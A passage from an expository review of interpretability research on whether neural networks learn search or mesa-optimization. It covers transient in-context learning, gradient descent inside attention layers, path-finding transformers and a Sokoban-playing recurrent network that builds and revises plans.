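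Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using checkpoints from 11 training runs. They repeated this for networks of different widths and for two other problems, estimating the mix of balls in an urn and classifying items. For regression, the formula explained an average of 97% of the variation in the networks' outputs.

Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time at which memorizing takes over:

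$$N^{*} = \left[\frac{\log 2\,\left(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\right)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Adding tasks makes the top of the fraction larger and the bottom smaller. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the fraction would quadruple the time, so the time can grow much faster than the number of tasks. It did in the urn experiments, although at the highest task counts the networks switched even later than the formula predicted.

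On this account, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found depends partly on how long the networks are trained. Wurgaft and colleagues saw urn networks shift slowly towards memorizing even with many tasks, whereas Raventós and colleagues had quadrupled the training time of their small networks without moving the threshold. The two results may be compatible, since the predicted time before networks shift to memorizing approaches infinity as the two predictors become indistinguishable.

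Wider networks memorized more, and their fitted $\beta$ was smaller, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity. If this holds more generally, the pressure towards short descriptions weakens as networks grow, which counts against the argument from compression. But $\beta$ is fitted, so it may also reflect other effects of width. Wurgaft and colleagues also assume a simple relation between a program's length and how difficult it is to implement in a transformer, which they consider a crucial limitation.

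### Speed, capacity and unfinished memorization

Loss and complexity alone don't determine the outcome. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer networks on Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A network can work out which of its training chains produced a sequence, or it can estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. To estimate them, it finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averages what came next.

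When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, the networks memorized them without learning this method. Just above that number, they learned the method first and later memorized anyway. Gibson and colleagues then slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing what the network could compute, and the threshold roughly doubled. The change left the loss and complexity of both solutions the same, so the difference must come from speed. Random starting values also affected the outcome. Among 64 networks trained on 94 chains and differing only in these values, some formed the general circuit early and others never did within 50,000 steps.

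Gibson and colleagues also estimate a second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, above which the general method should last indefinitely. They attribute it to the number of chains the memorizing circuit can store. That would explain why transience stops, at least in these small networks, but they extrapolated the figure from the growing delay before memorization.

These experiments treat memorizing and generalizing as separate circuits. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, show that generalization can be transient without separate circuits. They used kernel regression, an older method that can only combine a fixed set of features. On regression with 16 tasks, it first learned the average task and then approximated ridge regression, and their theory predicts that it will end by memorizing. Their experiments used up to 50,000 samples and closely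 matched the theory, which extends the curves to a trillion samples.

They attribute this to kernel regression learning the memorizing predictor in pieces, starting with the simplest. Simpler pieces have lower polynomial degree, meaning that fewer input values are multiplied together in a term. The terms up to degree three depend mainly on the average and spread of the training tasks, and together they come close to ridge regression. Higher-degree terms encode where the individual tasks lie. On this account, the general solution is the memorizing predictor before its higher-degree terms have been learned.

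Turnbull and Simon also tested this on transformers. When they removed the higher-order patterns from the training tasks but kept the number of tasks the same, the transformers memorized much later. The number of tasks therefore seems to matter mainly because a large random set resembles the full distribution. Transformers may still have separate circuits. Gibson and colleagues traced some, though on a different problem.

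Two other analyses find a similar effect of task diversity in simplified models. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the error on new tasks rose during training with 10 tasks but fell throughout training with 100 tasks. In *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), more tasks made a kernel method better on new tasks but worse on old ones, while a model that learned its own features mostly just improved on the new ones.

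### Gradient descent inside the layers

None of this explains how a transformer fits a function within a forward pass. It might use gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network. In the example with a hidden slope of 2.4, gradient descent starting from a slope of 0 with a step size of 0.15 gives estimates of 1.80, 2.25 and 2.36 after the first three steps.

A single attention layer can perform such a step. Starting from zero, one step of gradient descent gives this prediction for a new input $x$:

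$$\hat y = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

Each earlier output $y_i$ is weighted in proportion to how well its input $x_i$ matches the new input. Attention also compares the current item with earlier ones and sums information from them, weighted by the match. In linear attention, a simplified form without the usual normalization, the two calculations can be identical.

von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, looked for this in trained networks. Their transformers predicted the next state of a system that evolved by a fixed rule plus noise. Each sequence had its own random rule, so memorizing rules could not work. A network with one layer of linear attention learned one step of gradient descent almost exactly, which the researchers could see both in its parameters and in its errors.

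Deeper networks with $k$ layers performed about as well as $k$ steps of a faster variant of gradient descent, which also transforms the inputs between steps. This match is more convincing because the researchers had tuned the comparison algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the network. Probes could also read the next state more accurately from later layers. Similar errors and accurate probes are still weaker evidence than the parameters of the one-layer network. In a six-layer network with linear attention, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with 16 with almost no loss in performance, but they found the resulting formula hard to interpret as gradient descent.

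This fits the prediction that a network will run as many rounds of improvement as it has layers. The procedure is also simple in the sense that it uses few parameters, although each layer needs its own copy.

The procedure also worked outside the task the networks were trained on. When von Oswald and colleagues gave them ordinary regression examples, the networks' predictions improved with more examples. But the networks had learned to pair each item with the next, so they also paired each output with the unrelated input that followed it. Adding a specially trained separator between examples reduced the error.

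### Whether this is mesa-optimization

Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as an optimizer when it trains a network, so it is reasonable to count it as one when it runs inside a network too.

However, the procedure keeps one estimate and corrects it without comparing candidates, so it isn't search by the definition used for the mazes. In the example, the remaining error moves the slope from 1.80 to 2.25, and no step compares 2.25 with another value. The layer also reduces the squared error without having to compute it, so the objective is represented only implicitly.

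A good fit also doesn't reveal the method that produced it. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the least-squares answer for a simple regression from a closed formula, without gradient descent. The faster variant in von Oswald and colleagues' work approximates the matrix inverse in such a formula, so one could equally describe it as solving a set of equations. The one-step prediction above is a polynomial of degree three, since each term multiplies an example's output, a number from that example's input and a number from the new input. Kernel regression can learn such a polynomial without containing anything that resembles an optimizer.

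The memorizing predictor is closer to search. It has a list of candidates, scores each against the examples and returns an average dominated by the best. In the Markov chain networks, Gibson and colleagues found a circuit that condenses the sequence into a vector recording how likely each stored chain is. When they patched in the vector from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to that chain. This amounts to scoring a fixed list in parallel without generating new candidates, so it is at most a limited form of search, and it belongs to the solution that fails on new tasks.

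The procedure reduces an error on numbers in the input, and its only output is a prediction, so it has no goals in the world either. The safety worry about mesa-optimizers mainly concerns systems that choose actions, and the Sokoban network is a better test of those. Von Oswald and colleagues describe their result as a toy model.

### Pretrained language models

It is less clear whether language models learn in context this way. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that a transformer needs specific parameters to run such an algorithm, so proving that it can run one doesn't show that training produces those parameters. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that much of the evidence came from networks trained specifically on regression, while language models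 train on text and acquire in-context learning as a by-product.

Researchers tested LLaMa-7B, a language model from 2023, on a news-classification task, giving it the same eight examples in ten different orders. The model's output changed with the order, whereas standard gradient descent is unaffected by order because it averages over all the examples. The model's in-context outputs also differed from its outputs after the researchers trained it on the same examples by gradient descent.

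Shen and colleagues also point out that one proposed construction requires over 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, far more than in real models. This objection is weaker, because the same calculation would have few zeros if written in rotated coordinates.

The order test rules out an exact match with standard gradient descent, but not with every related procedure. Online gradient descent updates after each example, so its result depends on their order. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, describes an analysis in which a language model's restriction to reading from left to right leads to this procedure, which isn't guaranteed to reach the best fit. The survey still lists the mechanism of in-context learning in language models as an open question.

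## Path-finding and multi-step reasoning in small transformers

A formula can solve regression, so a network trained on regression has little need for search. Path-finding is a better test of whether networks learn to search, because nothing near a fork shows which branch leads to the goal. The usual program follows several branches and compares where they end. Several groups have trained small transformers on such tasks and looked for signs of search inside them.

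### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with six layers and 1.2 million parameters on trees of 16 nodes, each with at most two branches below it. The input lists the tree's connections in random order, followed by a goal and the root (the top node). The network has to output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. The training set covered only a small fraction of the possible trees, so memorized answers can't explain this accuracy.

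The tree below is smaller but works the same way.

```
      A
     / \
    B   C
   / \
  D   E
     / \
    F   G
       / \
      H   I
```

Suppose the goal is I and the network has to choose between B and C at A. It can do this without searching both branches, because each node has only one node above it, so the path upward from I never forks: I, G, E, B, A. To follow this path, the network's first layer attaches to each node the identity of the node above it, and copies the goal to the position where the network makes its prediction. In each later layer, an attention head looks up the node above the last one reached.

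Since the first layer only prepares the information, $L$ layers can climb $L-1$ steps, so the six-layer network can climb five. A three-layer network could handle goal E, because it would climb to B and then to A. From goal I, it would climb to G and then to E, but it would have no layers left to connect E to either B or C.

To check this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of an attention head with its output on another tree that had the same node at the same height above the goal. If the head's output encodes only that node, the swap should have no effect, and it had almost none for paths of up to five steps.

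For longer paths, the network also climbs from several other nodes at the same time. It stores these pieces of path at positions whose own content isn't needed, such as commas, and later layers join the pieces that overlap. In the example, one position could climb from I to E while another climbs from E to A, and a fourth layer could join the two. When the researchers overwrote the stored pieces with pieces from other trees, predictions changed little for paths of up to five steps but markedly for longer ones.

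The last two layers add a fallback rule. They raise the scores of the nodes directly below the current one, except those with nothing below them. In the example, C is a dead end, so the rule correctly favours B. If C also had nodes below it, the rule could not distinguish B from C.

The fallback is a heuristic. Climbing is a general method within its depth limit, but it isn't search, because each step has only one candidate. Brinkmann and colleagues did not measure the complexity of either method. The climbing rule is probably shorter than a search program, and dead-end filling on loop-free mazes probably is too.

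*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) shows the depth limit more clearly. A three-layer transformer followed chains of three facts perfectly, but its accuracy was 46.1% on chains of four and 25.1% on chains of five. The paper's theory implies that three layers can complete four steps only when the input lists the facts in a favourable order.

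### Graphs that fork in both directions

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) used graphs with one-way connections and no loops. Several connections can lead into a node as well as out of it, so working backward from the goal no longer avoids the forks. Given a start and a goal, the network has to name the next node on a path between them. Saparov and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, which is roughly how many steps ahead the network must look to tell the right branch from the others.

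The training graphs largely determined what the networks learned. Graphs with randomly placed connections usually have a lookahead of one or two, and a network trained on them did badly on harder problems. Training on star-shaped graphs, with chains radiating from the start, worked better but did not carry over well to random graphs. The researchers designed a third set so that heuristics would not help, with equal numbers of problems at every lookahead up to 20. After training on 883 million of these examples, a six-layer network was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph.

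Saparov and colleagues then disturbed individual attention links to find which ones the answer depended on. They concluded that the network stores, for each node, a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges a node's set with that of one of the farthest nodes in it, which can double how far the set reaches. In a chain of nodes numbered 1 to 9, the first layer can record that 1 leads to 2, the second that it leads to 3, the third that it leads to 5 and the fourth that it leads to 9. The trained network didn't always merge the largest sets available. This may be why a network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also managed 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

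This is closer to search than climbing a tree is. The candidates are the possible next nodes, and the criterion is whether the goal can be reached from them. But an example counts as explained in the analysis once the merges along the correct path have been traced. The analysis doesn't test whether the network also represents the wrong branches and rejects them because they fail, and showing that the network searches would require that evidence.

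Larger graphs were harder to learn. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task within 236 million examples fell towards zero as the graphs grew. More parameters did not solve the problem. On 31-node graphs, larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but the amount of data they needed to improve on it had no clear relation to their size.

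Letting the network write out a depth-first search did not help enough either. This search follows one branch to its end, then returns to the last fork with an untried branch. Three layers were enough for this version of the task at every size tested, but it still became harder to learn as the graphs grew. Each layer can double how far the network searches, so lack of depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and training often fails to find a method that the network could run.

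### Transformers trained on mazes

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained transformers on mazes to study how mesa-optimization might arise. In their project plan, *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, they suggested that a network might build several paths in parallel and output the shortest. They also thought it "fairly plausible" that the networks would learn no systematic search.

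The first networks' behaviour shows little sign of a working search. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that their best network reached the exit in 99.2% of loop-free 6×6 mazes but respected the walls in only 84.0%. On 7×7 mazes, which were denser than its training mazes of that size, it reached the exit in 98.4% and respected the walls in 29.7%. Some of its routes ran into a dead end and then jumped to the exit. A search that checked routes against the walls would have rejected those routes.

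The networks learned something more general than a list of routes. In another network, trained only on mazes without forks, one attention head focused on cells one open passage away from the current cell. During training, the best network's accuracy rose most sharply when probes became better at reading the maze's layout from its activations. This resembles grokking, but the timing alone doesn't show that the internal map caused the improvement.

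The later networks of Spies and colleagues solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes, and interventions confirmed that the networks used their internal maps. Switching a passage on in these maps worked better than switching one off. The networks could also handle more passages than any training maze contained if the researchers switched the extra ones on internally, but they failed when the input listed that many. Some failures on larger mazes may therefore come from difficulty reading a longer input rather than difficulty finding a path.

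These studies explain how the networks represent a maze much better than how they get from that representation to a route, so it is still unclear whether the networks search.

### When the training problems are too deep

Training can also fail to find a method because too many of the training problems need a deeper network. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to predict which nodes of a graph are connected. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs of 20 nodes, but their accuracy was close to zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains.

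Ye and colleagues proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can connect nodes up to $3^L$ steps apart. Two layers can therefore cover nine steps, the full length of a ten-node chain. The networks had enough layers to solve the chains but had not learned the method for doing so.

This happened because some training graphs contained pairs of connected nodes more than nine steps apart. The general method could not detect these connections, so training also strengthened a cruder rule that predicts a connection between nodes with many neighbours. That rule works on typical random graphs but fails on two separate clusters whose nodes all have many neighbours. When the researchers removed the graphs with these distant pairs from the training data, the same kind of network learned a method that also worked on the chains.

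Harder training problems can therefore push a network towards heuristics instead of a general method if that method needs more steps than the network can perform.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) examines how many steps a network can discover for itself, using star-shaped graphs with branches of equal length. Given the node at the end of one branch, the network has to name the first node on that branch. Earlier attempts to train transformers on such graphs had failed completely. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes the usual explanation. A network trained to output the whole path can find each later node from the one before it, so it learns nothing from those nodes about the first choice and ends up guessing.

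Xu and colleagues trained networks on only the first node, and each network saw problems of a single depth. A small eight-layer transformer learned to look three steps ahead but not four, and adding layers didn't help. GPT-4o (2024) and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after further training. GPT-5.4 (March 2026) reached seven with only a few examples in its prompt and its reasoning switched off. The researchers couldn't train it on the task, so seven is a lower bound.

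The language models trained on five-step problems also solved some problems with up to eight steps, but those trained directly on six, seven or eight steps stayed at chance. This may explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks got so much further, since their training data included short problems from which a network could learn one step and then extend it.

### Reasoning from stored facts

In all these tasks, the input contains the graph. *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024; originally titled *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*) instead studies networks that had to store the facts in their parameters and combine them within a forward pass.

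Their composition task chains two facts. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The researchers generated 2,000 entities with 20 facts each and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts, along with about 274,000 conclusions that follow from pairs of facts. They left 5% of the facts out of these pairs, so the network saw those facts only on their own.

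After about 14,000 steps, the network had fitted its training data but still got over 90% of unseen conclusions wrong. It took around 50 times as long to get nearly all of them right. Even after two million steps, it could not combine facts that it had never seen combined with others in training.

Wang and colleagues explain the delay by circuit efficiency, as Varma and colleagues do for modular addition, and use the number of stored facts as a rough measure of complexity. Memorization requires storing every fact and every conclusion, about 314,000 items, while the general circuit stores each fact at most twice, or 80,000 items. How soon the network generalized, relative to fitting its training data, depended on the mix of the data rather than its amount. Adding entities, which increases both counts in proportion, had no effect, but adding more conclusions per fact made the network generalize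 sooner. With 18 conclusions per fact, accuracy on unseen conclusions reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data.

The circuit's layout explains why the network failed on the remaining facts. The lower layers look up Barack's wife, and the upper layers look up Michelle's year of birth. A fact needed for the second step must be stored in the upper layers, even if the lower layers already contain it. Training does not push the network to store a fact there unless a conclusion in the training data uses it as a second step.

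The comparison task is to determine, for example, which of two people is older or whether they are the same age. The network grokked this task too, and it also succeeded with facts that had not appeared in any comparison during training. Here the lower layers look up both ages in parallel and the upper layers compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough, whether or not that fact has appeared in a comparison.

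Wang and colleagues then made the comparison task look much more like a search problem. They removed some people's ages from the training data and gave only comparisons between those people and others. Suppose the data imply that Rick is older than Ann, who is 60, and that Tom is younger than Bob, who is 50. Rick must be older than Tom, but proving it requires finding Ann and Bob. Each person in a question appeared in more than 50 facts on average, and each linking person, such as Ann or Bob, in more than 900.

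The grokked transformer answered 99.3% of these questions correctly. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models at the time, were given the facts in their prompts and scored at most 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The comparison is uneven because the small transformer had trained on these facts at length.

The grokked circuit answers a question by looking up two ages and comparing them, without searching for Ann or Bob. It is the same circuit as in the simpler comparison task. Compression made search unnecessary in this case, because the network had already learned most of the missing ages during training. If Rick is older than everyone aged 60 and younger than everyone aged 62, storing his age as 61 accounts for all those comparisons at once.

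### Repeating the same layers

The composition network failed because facts stored in its lower layers were not available to its higher layers. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, fixed this by running the same block of four layers several times, so that whatever the block stores is available at every step.

The looped network needed only two runs through the block to begin combining facts it had only seen on their own. An ordinary eight-layer transformer performs the same number of layer steps but never did this, so the improvement came from reusing layers. The looped network first memorized its training data, then generalized to new combinations of familiar pairs of facts, and much later to facts that were never combined in training.

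Extra loops also let networks follow longer chains than they had trained on, but too many loops made their answers worse. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, explain a similar failure mathematically for a simplified transformer that predicts which nodes are connected. After $t$ loops, its internal state is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right).$$

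Here $P$ describes one step of spreading from each node to its neighbours, and $E$ connects every pair of nodes equally. Each loop triples the number of steps. But training usually leaves $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which gradually erases the information about the graph. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, for example, the graph term keeps 88% of its weight after three loops, 2.6% after six and 0.002% after seven.

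Yang and colleagues trained a block with three loops on four-node paths. It solved 16-node paths perfectly with six loops, but failed with too few or too many. Even when a network can repeat a step, the step must be accurate enough to repeat, and the network must stop in time.

A transformer can also repeat a computation by writing out intermediate steps. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, language models that wrote out their steps solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees this way.

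Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, extend this to graphs with loops and dead ends. They prove that a two-layer transformer can write out a depth-first search, and that gradient descent can learn to do this from suitably chosen training data. This procedure is a search, since it tries branches and abandons those that fail. With more layers, each forward pass can also look further ahead. For $k \geq 3$, their $k$-layer construction can cover $1+2^{k-3}$ steps, which is nine steps for six layers and 129 for ten. But the proof of learning depends on carefully balanced data, and Saparov and colleagues' networks had trouble learning written depth-first search on larger graphs.

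A short search program is therefore of little use to a network that cannot repeat its steps. As in the puzzle game, each repetition needs its own copy of the step, so the program is no longer short. Merging sets of reachable nodes lets each layer search further, but the number of layers still limits how far the network can search.

Looping the layers or writing out the steps lets a transformer use the short program, but that program may not be a search. The looped networks of Kohli and Yang learned to follow chains and spread connections, with no sign that they compared routes. A recurrent network trained on Sokoban is a stronger test, because it can repeat its steps and has to choose between plans.

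## Sokoban: a network that builds and revises plans

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each one is on a target. A recurrent network trained to play it learned to plan routes for the boxes and revise them before moving. Researchers know where the network stores these routes and largely how it makes them, so the network is a much better test of learned planning than the path-finding transformers.

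### The game and the network

The levels in these experiments have an 8×8 area with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time, and stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. A push fails if a wall or another box is in the way, and the player can't pull boxes. A box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. The level then can't be solved unless that corner is a target.

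Other mistakes are harder to foresee. Suppose a target is at the entrance to a corridor, with one box beside it and another at the far end that also has to be moved. Pushing the near box onto the target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor.

*An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, called a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC. The standard version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, for nine steps in sequence. It also carries its memory over from one move to the next. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board, which gives the network a kind of internal board. The layers update these numbers with convolutions, which apply the same weights at every square and take input only from nearby squares. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, but other information travels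 only about one square per step.

Training used model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and adjusts its parameters to earn more reward. The network earned points for putting a box on a target and for finishing the level, and lost a fraction of a point for every move. Nobody gave it a planner or a model of the game for simulating moves.

Guez and colleagues suspected that the network planned anyway, because it solved more levels when given extra "thinking steps", in which it sees the same board again and the game ignores its move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six thinking steps at the start raised the success rate of a copy trained for that study by 4.7%. In the levels this copy solved only with the extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four moves too early without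 them.

### Reading the plans

Extra time might also help a network that has no plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore set three conditions for planning. The network must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. They tested another copy of the network, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

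For the first condition, the researchers trained two probes that read only the 32 numbers a layer stores for one square. One predicted which direction the next box to leave that square would go, if any did. The other predicted which direction the player would next step onto it from. In the second layer, the box probe had F1 scores of 0.91–0.93 for the four directions. (F1 penalizes both false alarms and misses, and a perfect score is 1.) A probe given only the square's contents scored at most 0.31. When the researchers drew the predictions for all squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

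The network seems to store its plan as this kind of map rather than as a list of moves. Probes for the move the network would make two, five or ten steps later did only slightly better than probes given just the board. But the map does cover moves far ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues' probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

The evidence for evaluation comes mainly from changes in the arrows. In one level, they first marked an appealing short route that was impassable, then switched to a longer one. In another, the network reassigned a box to a different target. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. These are selected examples, many from levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make the plans easy to see. More systematically, they found across 1,000 levels that the plan read by the probes predicted the network's eventual actions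 more accurately as the network ran through its layers during five thinking steps.

The network also gains time to plan by making extra moves. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every move reduces its reward. On hard levels, the F1 score of its plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per move while it circled, compared with 0.60 at similar times when it did not. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, these networks did so in place of much of their circling.

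### Making the network take the longer route

The third condition is that plans influence behaviour. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route to the same solution. In some levels the player could take either route to reach the boxes, and in others the player could push the last box to its target by either route. Without intervention, the network took the short route.

The researchers then edited the network's activations with the directions their probes had learned. They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the first square of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random probes of similar strength. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind.

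| Layer edited | Player's path, trained probe | Player's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes did surprisingly well in several cases, and their results varied widely between probes, so some edits can divert the network just by disturbing it. Still, the trained probes did better in every layer. The weakest case was the box's route in the first layer.

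Edits could also improve the network's play. It solved none of 200 levels with the corridor trap described above when it had no thinking time, but most of them when it did. Inserting the plan to step into the corridor, or to push the near box out of the way, had a similar effect to thinking time and let the network solve levels it otherwise failed.

Standard levels are a tougher test than the specially designed ones. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues changed a box's next move as intended in 49.3% of attempts. In 82.5% of cases, they could send the box in at least one new direction that did not obviously trap it. An edit that would have pushed a box against a wall tended to have no effect if the rest of the network's plan needed the box elsewhere.

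### How the network builds a route

The probes show that the network has a plan, but not how it makes one. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They call each of a layer's 32 numbers per square a channel, so the three layers have 96 channels. They identified 59 of these as path channels, which hold the planned movements of boxes and the player. For example, a high value in a "right" channel at a square means a box there will go right.

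Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover the moves after that. The network can therefore plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. A long-term channel holds the later move until the earlier one is over.

This example shows how a route forms. A box is on square 1 of a grid numbered like a telephone keypad, and the target is on square 9, with open floor all around. In the simplified diagram, R marks a planned push to the right, D a planned push down, and T the target.

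```
First marks        After extension

RD   .   .         RD   R   D
.    .   D         D    .   D
.    R   T         R    R   T
```

The first marks come from weights that respond to boxes and targets. The box on square 1 could go right or down, and a push down from 6 or right from 8 would move a box onto 9.

Other weights, the plan extension kernels, then lengthen each route one square at a time. Forward from the box, R spreads from square 1 to 2 and D from 1 to 4. Backward from the target, D spreads from 6 to 3 and R from 8 to 7. Another set of extension weights lets a route turn. These weights are smaller, so routes tend to run straight until something stops them. Targets and walls contribute negative values, which keep routes from continuing past them.

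Both routes in the diagram are now complete, and the box can take only one. The network selects one through a winner-takes-all mechanism. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, so whichever of R and D is slightly stronger on square 1 grows and the other fades. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the two competing channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

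Now suppose there is a wall on square 3. The wall puts a negative value on that square, and the same extension weights that build a route carry this value back along it to square 2 and then to square 1. This erases the failed route, and R becomes weaker than D on square 1.

The network derives the player's path from the box routes. It copies each planned push to the square behind the box, where the player has to stand, and extends a path from the player to that square. A few separate channels then pick out the next move.

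### Testing the mechanism

If path channels hold the plan, erasing their stored values should do much more damage than erasing those of the other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored values of chosen channels at every move, while letting the network recompute whatever it could from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

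Direct edits to the channels worked better than edits with the earlier probes. Editing the box channels redirected the network in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe. Editing the player's channels worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Both rates are lower because the player's channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Edits to the channels that hold the next move succeeded at least 99% of the time.

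The most important test for search examined how the network rejects routes. In a 20×20 level, a route the network was building backward from the target reached a fork, took the wrong branch and hit a wall. A negative value spread back from the wall to the fork, and the other branch then became active and met the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network kept the bad branch and planned to push the box through the wall.

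They then looked for similar events in 512 levels, where part of a route had suddenly lost more than half of its activation next to a negative value. Reversing the sign of that value preserved the route in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in short-term channels. The lower rate is probably because negative values in short-term channels also come from the winner-takes-all mechanism.

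Taufeeque and colleagues did most of this work on one network but checked four others trained from different random starting values. All four had short-term and long-term path channels and similar extension weights, and most clearly showed the winner-takes-all pattern. The researchers labeled the channels in these four networks with an automatic method that was less accurate than inspection by hand. Its F1 score was 73.7% for box and player channels in the original network.

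Du and Chung (2026) provide another partial check in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* They gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it formed plans, without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of 11 findings, including most of the probing results, but missed that routes grow from both ends. Bush and colleagues' findings were public in 2025, so the agents' underlying models may have been trained on them.

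### Whether this is search

The Sokoban network passes the strict test from the maze examples, at least for the route of a single box. That test requires evidence about rejected routes, and the network builds several candidate routes, marks some as failed and keeps one of the rest. Dead-end filling also works backward from walls, but it keeps both routes when two are open, instead of choosing one.

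In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They defined search in much the same way, but they looked for a separate score for each plan and found none. The thinking time a level required was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

The later analysis largely explains these results. Routes in the network compete square by square while they are still growing, and the strength of their activations determines which survives. The network does not list complete plans and score each one. A* examines positions one after another, so there is no particular reason to expect its workload to predict how long the network's parallel process takes.

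It is less clear that the network compares whole solutions to a level. Sokoban is hard mostly because the boxes get in each other's way, and the mechanism described so far doesn't explain what determines the order in which the network moves them. Taufeeque and colleagues report that it sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and returns to the first, which saves steps, but they can't yet explain how it does this. Small changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the player by one square, can also make the plan worse. In one level the network kept trying to put two boxes on the same target until time ran out.

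So the network searches for routes and probably uses heuristics for some of the rest of the task. That is still more search than expected under the heuristic view, since a network that only reacted to familiar arrangements of boxes would not form routes, reject them and replace them before it moves. The result fits the view that networks search when they can repeat their steps and the task offers few shortcuts.

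### When planning appears in training

Bush and colleagues trained their network for 250 million moves and saved a copy after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read its plans and how many more medium-difficulty levels it solved when given five thinking steps. The two measures rose together. Early copies had poorly formed plans and did not reliably benefit from the extra steps. The network became able to improve its plans during thinking steps over the same period.

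Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network for much longer, about two billion moves, but most of the benefit from thinking time had appeared by 70 million. The winner-takes-all weights formed even earlier. For the first 10 million moves they were close to zero, and if anything the channels for different directions slightly reinforced each other. By 19 million moves, less than 1% of the way through training, this had reversed and the final pattern was in place. It only grew stronger afterwards.

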